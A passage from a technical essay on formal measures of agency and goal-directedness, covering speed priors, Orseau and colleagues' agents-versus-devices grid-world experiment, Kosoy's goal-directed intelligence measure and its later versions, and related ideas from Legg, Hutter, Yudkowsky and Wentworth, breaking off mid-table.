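where S_Fast is Schmidhuber's prior, the first relation holds up to a constant factor, and the sums are over programs that print x. In both, doubling the running time costs one bit. But S_Fast charges two bits for each bit of program length, and S_Kt charges one.

Under S_Kt, an interpreted agent takes c + ℓ(u) + log t bits, so the limit on the odds rises from 2^c to 2^c × t. A crude planner that examines every sequence of 15 moves, with four choices per move, examines 4^15 = 2^30 sequences. This adds at least 30 bits, so with c = 20 the limit rises from 2^20 to at least 2^50. The limit also rises with the length of the trajectory, because a longer trajectory takes longer to compute, but doubling the time raises the limit by only one bit.

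This version of the prior is computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but still impractical. Filan and colleagues show that their prior takes doubly exponential time to compute and Schmidhuber's takes exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time. Penalizing programs for running time reduces predictive power surprisingly little. When a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, the number of errors made by a predictor based on either prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

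The speed prior creates the opposite problem, however. It penalises devices for computation time but does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning. Any deterministic device can be redescribed as an agent whose goal is to copy the device's behaviour, and if the time needed to compute that goal is not penalised, the copy may be penalised less than the original. As a result, Orseau and colleagues write, "everything may look like an agent". Their remedy is to penalise agents too, for example by lowering the prior weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ(u) to 2^−2ℓ(u).

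In the maze, suppose "always go up" is a 20-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps, and turning it into a behaviour-copying goal takes 20 more bits. The target still takes 14 bits and the planner 1,000, and running the planner takes 2^30 steps. The table gives the prior penalty for each description, with the penalty on goals doubled, and leaves out the small penalty for not knowing ε.

| Description | Counted as | Cost with S_Kt, in bits | Cost with S_Fast, in bits |
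|---|---|---|---|
| "Always go up", as a rule | device | 30 | 50 |
| "Always go up", as a behaviour-copying goal | agent | 80 | 80 |
| Reaching the target, with a free planner | agent | 28 | 28 |
| Reaching the target, through the interpreter | device | 1,044 | 2,058 |

The results in both columns match intuition. Without the doubling, the behaviour-copying goal would take 40 bits, fewer than the rule's 50 bits under S_Fast, so "always go up" would count as an agent.

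One criticism is that nothing singles out this particular penalty. Another is that it also counts against complex goals that aren't contrived. Whether the second is right depends on the speed prior. With S_Kt, a system with goal u scores 2ℓ(u) bits as an agent and c + ℓ(u) + log t bits as an interpreted device, so the agent description is less probable once the goal is longer than c + log t, or 1,030 bits in this example. Suppose a system really does plan towards a goal that takes 2,000 bits to specify. It scores 4,000 bits as an agent and 3,030 as a device, so the odds against its being an agent are at least 2^970 to 1, which seems clearly wrong.

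S_Fast removes this bias by counting lengths double on both sides. The agent description always scores better than its own interpreter, by 2c + log t bits. But S_Fast protects less well against copying. Its length term is only 40 bits larger for the behaviour-copying goal than for the rule it copies, so a device that runs for more than 2^40 steps would look like an agent again. With S_Kt, the copy of a 20-bit rule scores better than the rule only above 2^60 steps, and this threshold rises with the length of the rule.

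The factor of two has some justification, because it puts goals on the same scale as programs under Schmidhuber's prior. But Orseau and colleagues don't give this reason. They cite both versions of the speed prior without choosing one, and they offer the penalty only as an example.

### The grid-world experiment

In the experiment, a triangle moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four fixed balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter chooses its path, and Orseau and colleagues then calculate the two code lengths. They use neither the Solomonoff prior nor the speed prior.

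A device in this grid reacts only to its last action and to the kind of cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 contexts, and with four possible actions in each, there are 4^24 deterministic devices, or about 10^14. Devices can also be noisy. The mixture initially assigns equal probability to all four actions in every context, and these probabilities are then updated from the observed actions. If the system has been in a context n times and has taken a certain action k of those times, the probability of that action next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4).

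There are four goals, one for each balloon, each with a weight of 1/4. A goal gives a reward of 1 at its balloon and 0 everywhere else. The planner has access to the whole map.

| Behaviour | Device code, in nats | Agent code, in nats | Shorter code, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 19.5 |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | device, 17.2 |
| Direct route to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 6.9 |
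| Route of 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 11.5 |
| Switching goals, with a prior that allows switches | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 34.2 |
| Switching goals, without that prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 27.7 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 2.5 |

The posteriors that Orseau and colleagues print agree with these differences, apart from a slip of 0.07 nats for circling.

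It helps to compare the code lengths with pure guessing, which costs ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per move. Guessing 25 moves costs 34.7 nats. For the circling system, the agent code is longer than that, so the four balloons are worse than useless for predicting it. The device code is about half as long. To see where 18 nats might come from, imagine a small loop that passes through four contexts six times each, always with the same response. The probability of six identical responses in one context is

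$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac36\cdot\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac69=\tfrac1{84},$$

so four contexts cost 4 ln 84, or 17.7 nats. Most of this is the cost of learning the rule, and further laps would add little.

The direct route is the least decisive of the agent results. Its odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, are high, but a short route with few turns is also fairly easy to describe as a reaction to what is in front.

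The 66-step route shows how much error the agent model tolerates. A wrong move adds at most two steps, the move itself and the one that undoes it, so a route that is 30 steps too long must contain at least 15 wrong moves. The agent code is still shorter than guessing, at 72.04 nats against 91.5. The device code also beats guessing, but by less. Giving devices their position on the map wouldn't have helped much by itself, because a device that learned a separate response for each cell would have to guess on its first visit there, and so at every step of a route that never crosses itself.

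In the switching example, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one, so neither goal fits the whole path. If the agent model assumes a single goal throughout, the device code is 27.7 nats shorter than the agent code, and a path that any human observer would call purposeful counts as mechanical. Orseau and colleagues therefore allow the goal to change at step t with a probability of 1/(t + 1). This adds at most ln(t + 1) nats if the goal never changes, and each change adds roughly that much again plus the nats needed to specify the new goal. With this prior, the agent code shrinks from 92.14 nats to 30.30. This revision is well motivated, since earlier research found that people do switch goals halfway, but it also shows how easily an agent can fail the test because the list of agents is too short.

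The random system has a probability of 0.92 of being a device because the device mixture lost fewer nats than the agent mixture by fitting regularities that weren't there, not because it found a mechanism. Both mixtures do worse than guessing, which takes 138.6 nats for 100 moves. The paper's counts of how often each action followed each context cover 99 of the moves, and they do give 141.64 nats in the device formula. If pure chance were a third hypothesis with the same prior probability as the other two, it would get about 95 per cent of the posterior.

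Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say that the wall-following system "wants to avoid walls", but their list of goals did not include this one. Adding it probably wouldn't have changed the result. A system whose only goal is to avoid walls is indifferent between all the moves that don't hit one, so in open space this goal predicts no better than guessing, while the rule "turn right at a wall" predicts nearly every move.

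### Do the two classes capture the two stances?

Orseau and colleagues present devices as the formal version of Dennett's physical stance and leave out the design stance. But a rule like "turn right at a wall" is closer to an instruction in a manual than to a physical description, and critics have argued that devices really correspond to the design stance. This seems right for the experiment, since all 10^14 devices are reaction rules that don't refer to what the triangle is made of. The objection is weaker for the universal version, where the computable rules include a full simulation of the system's parts. But that simulation is long and slow, so it would have almost no influence if a short rule gave the same predictions. In either case, the objection changes only the interpretation of the calculation. A high posterior for "device" means that a rule predicts the behaviour better than a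 goal does, and people may well have designed that rule for a purpose.

Another objection is that a trivial goal, rather than a contrived one, could beat all others once the list is no longer hand-picked. The constant goal is very short and fits every policy, but it predicts moves only at chance, so each move takes two bits to encode when there are four to choose from. Suppose the constant goal takes 4 bits to describe and the target cell 14. If the system always takes the single best move towards the target, the target goal has the shorter total after 7 moves, even counting the extra bits needed because ε is unknown. If the goals' description lengths are doubled, it takes 12 moves.

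The same objection covers "almost trivial" goals, such as a reward that is constant except in one state. The balloon goals fit this description, since their reward is 0 everywhere except at the balloon, but they are not nearly trivial. Because later rewards are discounted, that single exception makes the shortest routes better than all the others, so the goal makes sharp predictions throughout the grid. A goal's triviality depends on how many actions tie for best, and the simplicity of the reward function is a poor guide to that. A goal of avoiding one particular cell would be nearly trivial, since most moves anywhere else would tie.

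The objection does hold for random behaviour. Suppose we add the constant goal to the experiment and weight all five goals equally. Under the constant goal, 100 random moves take 138.6 nats to encode, plus 1.6 to name one goal out of five, for a total of 140.2. The device code is 141.64 nats long. The probability that a randomly moving system is an agent would then be about 0.8. (This assumes that when all moves tie, the error probability goes back to the tied moves. The paper's formula, taken literally, still reserves it for wrong moves that don't exist, which happens to keep the constant goal from beating the device code.) Oesterheld's approach suggests counting probability on constant goals as evidence that the system has no preferences. Orseau and colleagues would have to move the constant goal from the agents to the devices, and then decide how to treat nearly constant goals.

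The most serious objection is that pursuing a goal is different from being good at it. An average chess player who faces a grandmaster is plainly trying to win, but has no chance. The error rate ε is supposed to allow for this, but it treats all mistakes as equally likely, and human mistakes aren't. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, and the player chooses the best one 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the second or third best. With ε = 0.6, the formula spreads 60 per cent of the probability over 29 moves, most of which this player would never consider. Its average log loss is about 2.7 nats per move, compared with 3.4 for random guessing. A model that split the 60 per cent evenly between the second and third best moves would average only 1.1. Over a game of 40 moves the difference is about 64 nats, more than any margin in the grid-world experiment. A device that captured the player's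 habits could therefore easily have a higher posterior probability than the agent, and we would conclude that the player isn't trying to win.

An agent sometimes fails because of false beliefs rather than bad planning. The formalism of Orseau and colleagues allows the agent's model of its environment to be wrong and to improve as it learns, but in their grid-world experiment the planner has the correct map. A more complete version could give each agent both a goal and a set of beliefs, though the beliefs would then need prior weights too.

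*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which shares an author with *Agents and Devices*, calls its result a kind of "no-go theorem" and says it challenges the Bayesian approach. If suitable beliefs can make any deterministic policy optimal, an observer can't recognise agents by any special behaviour. This doesn't refute the Bayesian calculation, because two hypotheses can both allow every behaviour and still give very different probabilities to the one that occurs. But the answer has to come from the weights and the error model, since the data alone can't exclude either description.

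According to the same paper, a mechanistic description and a description in terms of goals and beliefs are two explanations of one system's behaviour rather than competing hypotheses. If so, it's odd to give them probabilities that sum to 1. AlphaGo's policy network is a large set of weights and also plays to win, and more evidence for one shouldn't make us doubt the other. Orseau and colleagues largely agree, since they call the probability subjective and say that every physical system can be described either way. Their posterior is easiest to defend as a score for how well each kind of description predicts the system, given the description's length. The code lengths already provide that score and, unlike the posterior, also show when both descriptions are bad, as with the random walk.

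## Goal-directedness as performance that no simple policy can match

Vanessa Kosoy's 2020 definition measures goal-directedness by the length of the shortest program that performs at least as well as the system does, however good or bad that performance is. Unlike the telos margin, it doesn't credit only systems that are exactly optimal, and unlike the Bayesian comparison, it doesn't need a realistic model of a system's mistakes.

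A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad K(\pi')\ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+K(U)+g.$$

The prior ζ represents beliefs about the environment, and the expectation is a policy's expected utility if those beliefs are right. The condition on the left picks out the policies that do at least as well as π. The condition on the right requires each of them to take at least g more bits to describe than the total bits counted for the goal and the beliefs. The definition needs to hold for only one goal and prior, so π's score is the largest g that any such pair gives.

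Suppose the goal takes 100 bits to write down, the term for the prior is 200 bits, and the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 5,000 bits. This pair gives g = 5,000 − 200 − 100 = 4,700. The length of π itself doesn't enter the sum, so if π has many arbitrary behaviors that don't affect its performance, K(π) might be 50,000 bits, but g would still be 4,700.

Mistakes lower the score gradually. If π sometimes makes mistakes, more policies do as well, and the shortest of them may be only 3,000 bits long, which would make g 2,700.

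But the score also depends on skill, as the word "intelligence" suggests. A beginner who loses every game of chess does no better than a program that plays the first legal move it finds, so the goal of winning gives a g of about zero. He scores somewhat higher if we choose a prior under which he mostly plays other beginners, since he may beat them more often than the simple program would.

### The charge for beliefs

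The Solomonoff prior over environments, ζ₀, gives some weight to every computable environment and more to the simpler ones. The term D_KL(ζ₀||ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two lists of weights ν and μ over the same components, it is

$$D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_i \nu_i\log\frac{\nu_i}{\mu_i}.$$

Kosoy treats each prior as a mixture of environments, with weights ν for ζ₀ and μ for ζ, and chooses the components that make the divergence smallest. If ζ contains ζ₀ as one component with weight 2^−n, we can put all of ν on that component, so the divergence is at most log(1/2^−n) = n bits.

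The measure must penalise beliefs because any behaviour is optimal for a system that believes anything else will end in disaster. If the system is certain of this, ζ gives no weight to some environments to which ζ₀ gives weight, so the formula divides by zero and the penalty is infinite. If it assigns probability 2^−200 to ζ₀ being the better guide, the penalty is at most 200 bits, and this upper bound rises as the probability shrinks.

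### What trivial goals earn

Under this definition, a policy has almost no goal-directedness with respect to a contrived goal. An example is the behaviour-copying goal U_π, where π is a patternless table of moves in the maze. Only π is optimal for U_π, so the shortest policy that does as well takes 20,000 bits. But a program for U_π also gives us π, because we can try each action and see which one scores a point. K(U_π) is therefore at least 20,000 bits minus a small constant, and subtracting it from the policy's 20,000 bits leaves about zero.

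The constant goal fails for a different reason. Every policy does equally well by it, including the shortest one. If the shortest policy takes no more than the 20 bits of "always go up", and the constant goal takes 4, the difference is at most 16 bits whatever the system does. Because the constant goal is available for every policy, it also keeps g from falling far below zero.

"Always go up" itself can't score more than 20 bits with any goal or prior. Every policy does at least as well as itself, so

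$$g(\pi)\le K(\pi)-K(U)-D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$$

for whichever pair gives the best score. Campolo had to appeal to robustness to explain why this policy has no goal, whereas here its shortness is enough. The same inequality limits the system that heads for a target cell. If we grant it the layout of the maze, that goal gives a score of at most 1,000, the length of the planner.

Contrived beliefs are a bigger problem. Kosoy writes that one cannot cheat by encoding the policy in the prior or the utility function, since that would leave no difference in complexity. She is right about the utility function, but the argument seems to fail for the prior, because the divergence penalizes certainty, not complexity.

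In one hypothetical world, a system sees all 10,000 cells of the maze, one at a time. A light stays on as long as every move matches the patternless table and goes off for good at the first mismatch. The goal, which takes perhaps 100 bits to state, is to keep the light on, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9999 per step. Suppose the prior gives this world a weight of 1,023/1,024 and gives ζ₀ the remaining 1/1,024. By the rule above, the charge is then at most 10 bits.

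A policy that departs from the table, even at the last cell, loses more than a third of the score available in this world and can gain at most 1/1,024 of the maximum score elsewhere. So every policy that does as well as the table must reproduce it, which takes 20,000 bits, and g is about 19,890 for behaviour that has no pattern. To avoid this result, the definition would also have to penalise the complexity of the prior, as Kosoy's later version does.

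### Why acting well can take more bits than stating the goal

As we saw earlier, a planner turns any short description of a goal and a prior into a short description of the behaviour. Comparing π with rival policies doesn't by itself avoid this problem. If some program could find the best policy for U and ζ, it would do at least as well as π, and it would be longer than the descriptions of U and ζ only by the length of a planner.

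Kosoy avoids this problem by making ζ₀ a mixture of computable environments that is not itself computable. A prior at a finite divergence from ζ₀ must also give non-negligible weight to every computable environment. No computable prior can do that, because for any program that assigns probabilities to the next observation, there is a simple environment that always produces the observation to which the program gave the lower probability. So although "the best policy for U and ζ" is a short description, it can't be run as a program.

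It follows that computable policies can have scores as high as we like. Use ζ₀ as the prior, so that the charge for beliefs is zero, and pick a goal for which every computable policy falls short of the best possible score, although some come as close to it as we want. Only finitely many policies take n bits or fewer, so one of these is the best. Now consider all the computable policies that beat it, and call the shortest of them π_n. Any policy that does as well as π_n also beats everything of n bits or fewer, so it must be at least as long as π_n. Hence

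$$g(\pi_n)\ge K(\pi_n)-K(U),\qquad K(\pi_n)>n.$$

The argument shows that these policies exist but doesn't tell us how to find one.

Kosoy calls a policy π perfectly goal-directed if g is infinite, meaning that no computable policy can match its expected utility. Such a policy can't be computable, since it would then match itself with a program of finite length, so no machine we could build is perfectly goal-directed. The policy must also be optimal, because if some other policy did better, a computable approximation to that other policy would do at least as well as π.

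### Charging for time and memory

Because K ignores running time, the definition fits familiar cases poorly. A minimax program that searches every line of chess to the end of the game is short and plays perfectly, though in practice it would never finish choosing its first move. The goal of winning at chess therefore can't give any player a g above the length of that program.

Kosoy originally thought that charging for computation was the only way to rescue the idea, and she noticed afterwards that the uncomputability of ζ₀ was enough. The earlier version is still the more realistic one. It uses a program P that builds a circuit, which then works out the system's actions step by step. The cost of a policy is

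$$C=|P|+a\log t_{\text{run}}+b\,s_{\text{run}}+c\log t_{\text{pre}}+d\,s_{\text{pre}}.$$

t_run is the size of the circuit, and s_run is the larger of its depth and the number of bits it carries from one step to the next. The precomputation terms, t_pre and s_pre, are the time and memory that P uses to build the circuit. For a learning system, precomputation corresponds to training, and running corresponds to using the trained system. The coefficients a, b, c and d convert each resource into an equivalent number of bits of program.

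Taking the logarithm of running time makes searching for an answer count about as much as writing it down. A program that searches for an n-bit answer by brute force may have to try 2^n candidates, and the base-2 logarithm of 2^n is n. If the logarithm is given a weight of 1, searching for a 30-bit password therefore counts the same as storing it.

The bounded definition replaces K with C throughout, and its ζ₀ gives a weight proportional to 2^−C to each program that outputs an environment with finitely many states. When a commenter asked whether C(U) was a typo for K(U), Kosoy replied that it wasn't, since the program for a utility function also outputs circuits that someone has to run. A goal that is slow to evaluate therefore counts as more complex. This prevents the problem that Orseau and colleagues had with the speed prior, where devices were penalised for their running time but behaviour-copying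 goals were not.

When running time counts toward complexity in this way, a gap between the complexity of stating a problem and that of solving it no longer depends on anything uncomputable. Suppose an environment keeps showing a system new 2,000-bit numbers, each the product of two secret primes of equal length, and the goal is to output the factors. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, so the goal has low complexity. Trying every possible factor takes up to 2^1,000 steps, which adds 1,000 bits to the policy's complexity if each doubling of running time counts as one bit.

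However, g depends on the policy that needs the fewest resources, and there are much faster ways to factor numbers than trying every candidate. There may be even faster methods that nobody has discovered. To show that a factoring system has a high g, we would have to prove that no such method exists, and mathematicians have been unable to prove any result of this kind about factoring.

Because of the logarithm, feasible amounts of computation also add little. With a weight of 1 on time, a trillion trillion steps add only 80 bits, less than the length of the goal in the first example. We could raise that weight, but searching for a password would then add more bits than storing it. The measure doesn't take the logarithm of memory, so for a large system the score could depend mostly on the weight given to memory. Kosoy leaves the weights open.

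Kosoy says that raising the prices can lower a policy's g by at most a constant, and she thinks that a policy that is perfectly goal-directed at low prices stays so at higher ones. One could therefore vary a single price and measure a system by the lowest price at which it is perfectly goal-directed. She also points out that weights of the form 2^−C resemble the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution in physics, with prices acting like temperature, and suggests that this lowest price might mark something like a phase transition.

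### The wrapper objection

One commenter doubted that the definition excludes anything, because a simple wrapper turns any deterministic policy into the goal of copying that policy's behaviour, with only a few extra bits.

Kosoy replied that such a goal is as complex as the policy, which makes g about zero. A high g requires the policy to be much more complex than the goal, so in her view even an overhead of a few bits is very large. For g to be high, the overhead would have to be "substantially negative".

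The commenter still objected that if we compress the reward function, the wrapper lets us compress the policy by the same amount. Then C(π) ≤ C(U) + e for some small constant e, so the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy replied that this holds for the contrived goal but not for others.

Her answer is correct. The inequality holds for U_π because we can read the right action from it. For the goal of factoring large numbers, we can't read the factors from the rule for checking them, and turning that rule into a policy means solving the factoring problem. But the commenter's worry applies whenever planning is easy, as it is in the maze.

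### Universal intelligence and optimisation power

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, had already proposed a measure of intelligence that uses Kolmogorov complexity. They define the universal intelligence of a policy as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi},$$

where V is the expected total reward that π receives in environment μ, and E contains every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

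Complexity therefore determines how much weight each test environment gets, with simpler environments counting for more, but the complexity of goals is not penalized. The measure rests on the assumption that the system wants the rewards it receives from the environment. An ideally capable agent that wants as little reward as possible would have the lowest possible universal intelligence, but its g would be as high as that of an equally capable reward-seeking agent, give or take the few bits needed to negate the utility function.

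Legg and Hutter also use their measure to compare specialists with generalists. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. Kosoy's measure lets us choose the goal and prior that suit the system best, so narrowness alone doesn't lower a system's score.

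They distinguish the complexity of an environment from its difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the system does. They suggest that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex. They don't use difficulty in their formula, because their weights are meant to favour agents that prefer simple hypotheses. But Kosoy's definition starts from the length of the shortest policy that does as well as π, which measures difficulty in this sense.

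In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy objects that universal intelligence presupposes a goal, and that it depends on the choice of reference machine with no bound like the invariance constant for Kolmogorov complexity.

Her definition is closer to an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure of how large each set of outcomes is. If x is the outcome that a system achieves, its optimisation power is

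$$OP=-\log\frac{\text{measure of the outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{measure of all outcomes}}.$$

An outcome in the best millionth has an optimisation power of about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such proposals, explicitly defines the baseline as a default distribution, which can represent what we would expect if the system took no action.

Kosoy notes that, for fixed U and ζ, g is essentially optimisation power with the policy itself as the outcome and weights of 2^−C, or 2^−K in the unbounded version. If the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 5,000 bits, the policies at least as good as π have a total weight of at least about 2^−5,000, so π's optimisation power is at most about 5,000 bits. It could be lower, because many slightly longer policies might together have more weight than the shortest one.

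Measuring policies and measuring outcomes can give very different results. Thirty heads in a row have a probability of 2^−30, so a coin that lands this way has 30 bits of optimisation power with respect to getting as many heads as possible. The policy "always land heads" is very short, though, so its g is about zero. Yudkowsky also denies that such a coin wants anything, but he needs a separate rule to reach that conclusion. His rule is that we should speak of optimisation only if there is no better description without it, and "the coin always comes up heads" is a better description.

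He links goals to compression much as Dennett does. Learning what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of what happens later by more than the length of the message that told us. He also suggests that, when we know a utility function and the likely effects of each plan, we can measure how improbably good a plan is instead of how improbable its outcome is. Kosoy's definition measures much the same thing for policies.

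Readers of the essay pointed out that optimisation power ignores the number of attempts a system makes, so exhaustive search gets the highest possible score. The unbounded version of g has the same fault, since a short program that searches exhaustively counts as a simple way to match a system's performance. The bounded version counts the search time, but only its logarithm.

Another reader compared optimisation power to a p-value, because it adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one. If every optimiser we might meet would reach at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, a high g means that few simple policies do as well, but the probability that the system is an agent also depends on what else we might have found.

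### Conjectures and open problems

Kosoy has stated several conjectures about g. One is that chance rarely produces intelligence. A short deterministic program can't output a policy with a high K, so it can't output one with a high g either. A short program that flips coins can easily output a policy with a high K, because most long strings are incompressible, but she expects almost none of these policies to be any good at anything. In her 2023 formulation, if a program ϖ turns a sequence r of fair coin flips into a policy, then

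$$\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[g(\varpi(r))\bigr]\lesssim K(\varpi),$$

where ≲ allows a constant error. On this conjecture, a 1,000-bit program can't expect to produce a g much above 1,000 by luck. The first definition won't support such a result if the example of the light is right, since under it a randomly chosen table of moves can score nearly 20,000 bits.

She also asks for an intelligence hierarchy, a guarantee that g takes values all along the scale without large gaps. The task is to find a function f that grows as slowly as possible, such that for every n some policy has a g between n and f(n). A related open problem is whether any machines with n internal states come close to the upper limit on their g. Their policies take at most about n log n bits to describe, so their g can't be much higher than that.

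Kosoy also asks how hard it is to evaluate g, either from the policy's program or by querying what the policy would do, and how hard it is to produce a policy with a given g. The unbounded g must be hard to evaluate for some of the same reasons as K. To show that a policy's g is high, we must prove that no short policy performs as well, and Chaitin's theorem prevents us from proving a very high K for any particular policy.

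A bolder conjecture is that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals. It implies that if a policy has a very high g for two pairs of goal and prior, the best policy for either pair is nearly optimal for the other. We might then disagree about what an agent wants, but acting on either answer would serve it about equally well. The conjecture conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann's thesis that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences.

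A critic replied that two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture wouldn't let us infer the true one. Kosoy agreed, but said the aim is to perform well on the unknown goal, ideally better than the observed system can with its limited computing power, rather than to infer the goal. She added that she thought her formal statement was false, although another version might work.

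Her 2023 attempt to state a uniqueness result also failed. She assumed a known prior and a single policy that is ideal for two computable utility functions. She conjectured that, close to any given history, each function would equal the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, which would leave the agent's choices between gambles unchanged.

A reader objected that in Go, the winning strategy should stay the same if some weird position that never arises in good play is worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was "obviously false" and gave a cleaner counterexample. Changing any utility function to zero for everything that follows an action the policy never takes leaves the policy ideal, but the two functions then differ by more than scale. She suggested that a repaired version might hold. Any repaired version would have to ignore the agent's preferences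 about situations it never lets happen, and we may care about some of those preferences, such as the ones that would guide it if someone forced it down a different path.

### Later versions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames the measure the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, and defines it as

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Bigl(\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Bigr).$$

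The minimum is the length of the shortest policy that does as well as π, and the supremum picks the most favourable goal and beliefs. The system's beliefs, which could previously be any prior, must now be the Solomonoff prior ζ_M of some universal machine M. The formula includes a penalty for describing the goal and the machine together.

This closes the gap in the original charge. The Solomonoff prior of any universal machine gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, so no system can be completely dogmatic. A machine that gives a large weight to the world with the light must have a very short program for that world. A description of the machine must then contain the patternless table, which takes about 20,000 bits and cancels the gain.

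Kosoy notes that g is infinite for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. For a computable policy, g is at most about K(π), and there are computable policies of arbitrarily high complexity for which g nearly equals K(π). She therefore suggests reading g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

She also considers a variant that replaces the length of the shortest rival with the total weight of all rivals:

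$$g'(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Bigl(\log\frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]\bigr]}-K(U,M)\Bigr),$$

where ξ is a Solomonoff prior over policies. This is optimisation power less the cost of the goal and beliefs. The variant can't exceed g by more than a constant, but it is an open question whether it can be much lower. A third version averages over goals and machines instead of choosing the best pair.

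To infer a goal, Kosoy fixes the prior and looks for the utility functions with the highest or nearly the highest score. This will usually rule out the behaviour-copying goal, which scores about zero. She doesn't expect a stable answer for every system, because there is no natural way to assign a utility function to a rock. For policies with a high score, she hopes the answer will hardly depend on the language used to measure description length.

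A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised the serious difficulty that explicit optimisers are short programs. Suppose a general planner that approximates AIXI, and gets better with a larger search budget, takes 1,000 bits and its goal takes 100. Its budget could be set by applying the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, to some 20-bit number, and a program for that function might take another 100 bits. The whole agent takes 1,220 bits, so its g can't be much more than that. Yet its budget is far beyond anything a physical computer could use, and it pursues its goal about as hard as any program could.

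The commenter presented this as a heuristic argument, since a larger budget might not improve the policy for every goal. Kosoy accepted the point. She called the unbounded measure "only a toy model" for this reason and said a realistic one should penalize computation, as her bounded version does. She eventually wants to base the penalty on what she calls a frugal universal prior, a replacement for the Solomonoff prior that agents with limited computing power could use, but finding such a prior is an open problem. A penalty for time would certainly raise the score of the agent with the Ackermann budget. It would raise the score of a planner that runs on real hardware much less, because the planner's running time adds only tens of bits unless time is penalized heavily.

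All these versions define a policy by dividing the world into an agent and an environment that exchange actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel (2021) object to this division in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Physics has no such division, so a hypothesis about the agent's observations needs extra rules to locate the agent and translate between physical states and what it sees. They think these rules probably take more bits to specify than the laws of physics, so measuring simplicity from the agent's point of view makes simple physical laws look complicated.

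Their alternative describes the universe by its physical states and the programs it runs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations are taking place, and one can locate an agent by finding the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's program. Kosoy later remarked that it seems impossible to define an ideal agent in this framework, so a measure of agency is needed instead.

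The framework originally had an awkward condition on goals. Roughly, an agent had to prefer a universe that runs more computations, so nothing could be worse than the destruction of everything. A commenter objected that people can easily imagine worse outcomes and asked how the framework could model humans. Kosoy replied that she didn't know, but listed some possibilities. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that remove the condition.

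Kosoy wants such a measure partly so that an AI system could work out what a person is trying to do and then do it better. But she notes that we can probably infer a goal exactly only as g approaches infinity, and a policy with infinite g is already optimal, so the AI could not improve on it. At any finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She considers giving the AI extra actions or observations, so that it could improve even on an optimal policy, but would prefer that its advantage come from better thinking.

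## Views that measure the complexity of outcomes or trajectories

The measures so far apply description length to a goal, a policy or both. We can also apply it to the outcomes a system brings about. For example, someone who builds a house may start with lumber in any of a huge number of arrangements and still end up with one of the relatively few that count as a house.

### Utility as a code for outcomes

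In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) takes the example of building a house from an essay by Alex Flint and argues that optimising something means making it compressible under a particular model. The builder's model gives a high probability to worlds with a house, so an efficient code for that model gives those worlds short codewords. Building the house therefore shortens the description of the world in that code.

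This works for any goal. Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x, and give each outcome the probability

$$P(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}2^{u(x')}.$$

The codeword for x then has −log P(x) = log Z − u(x) bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens it by one bit. If Q_a(x) is the actual probability of x when the system makes choice a, the average codeword length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_a}[-\log P(X)]=\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{Q_a}[u(X)].$$

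Z is the same for every choice, so the choice with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected code. Conversely, any model P gives a utility function u = log P.

Suppose a house has utility 3 and a pile of lumber has utility 0. Then Z = 2³ + 2⁰ = 9, so the model assigns probability 8/9 to the house and 1/9 to the lumber. Their codewords are 0.17 and 3.17 bits long. The table compares three builders with different probabilities of success.

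| Chance of a house | Expected utility | Expected code length, in bits | Entropy of the outcome | Divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
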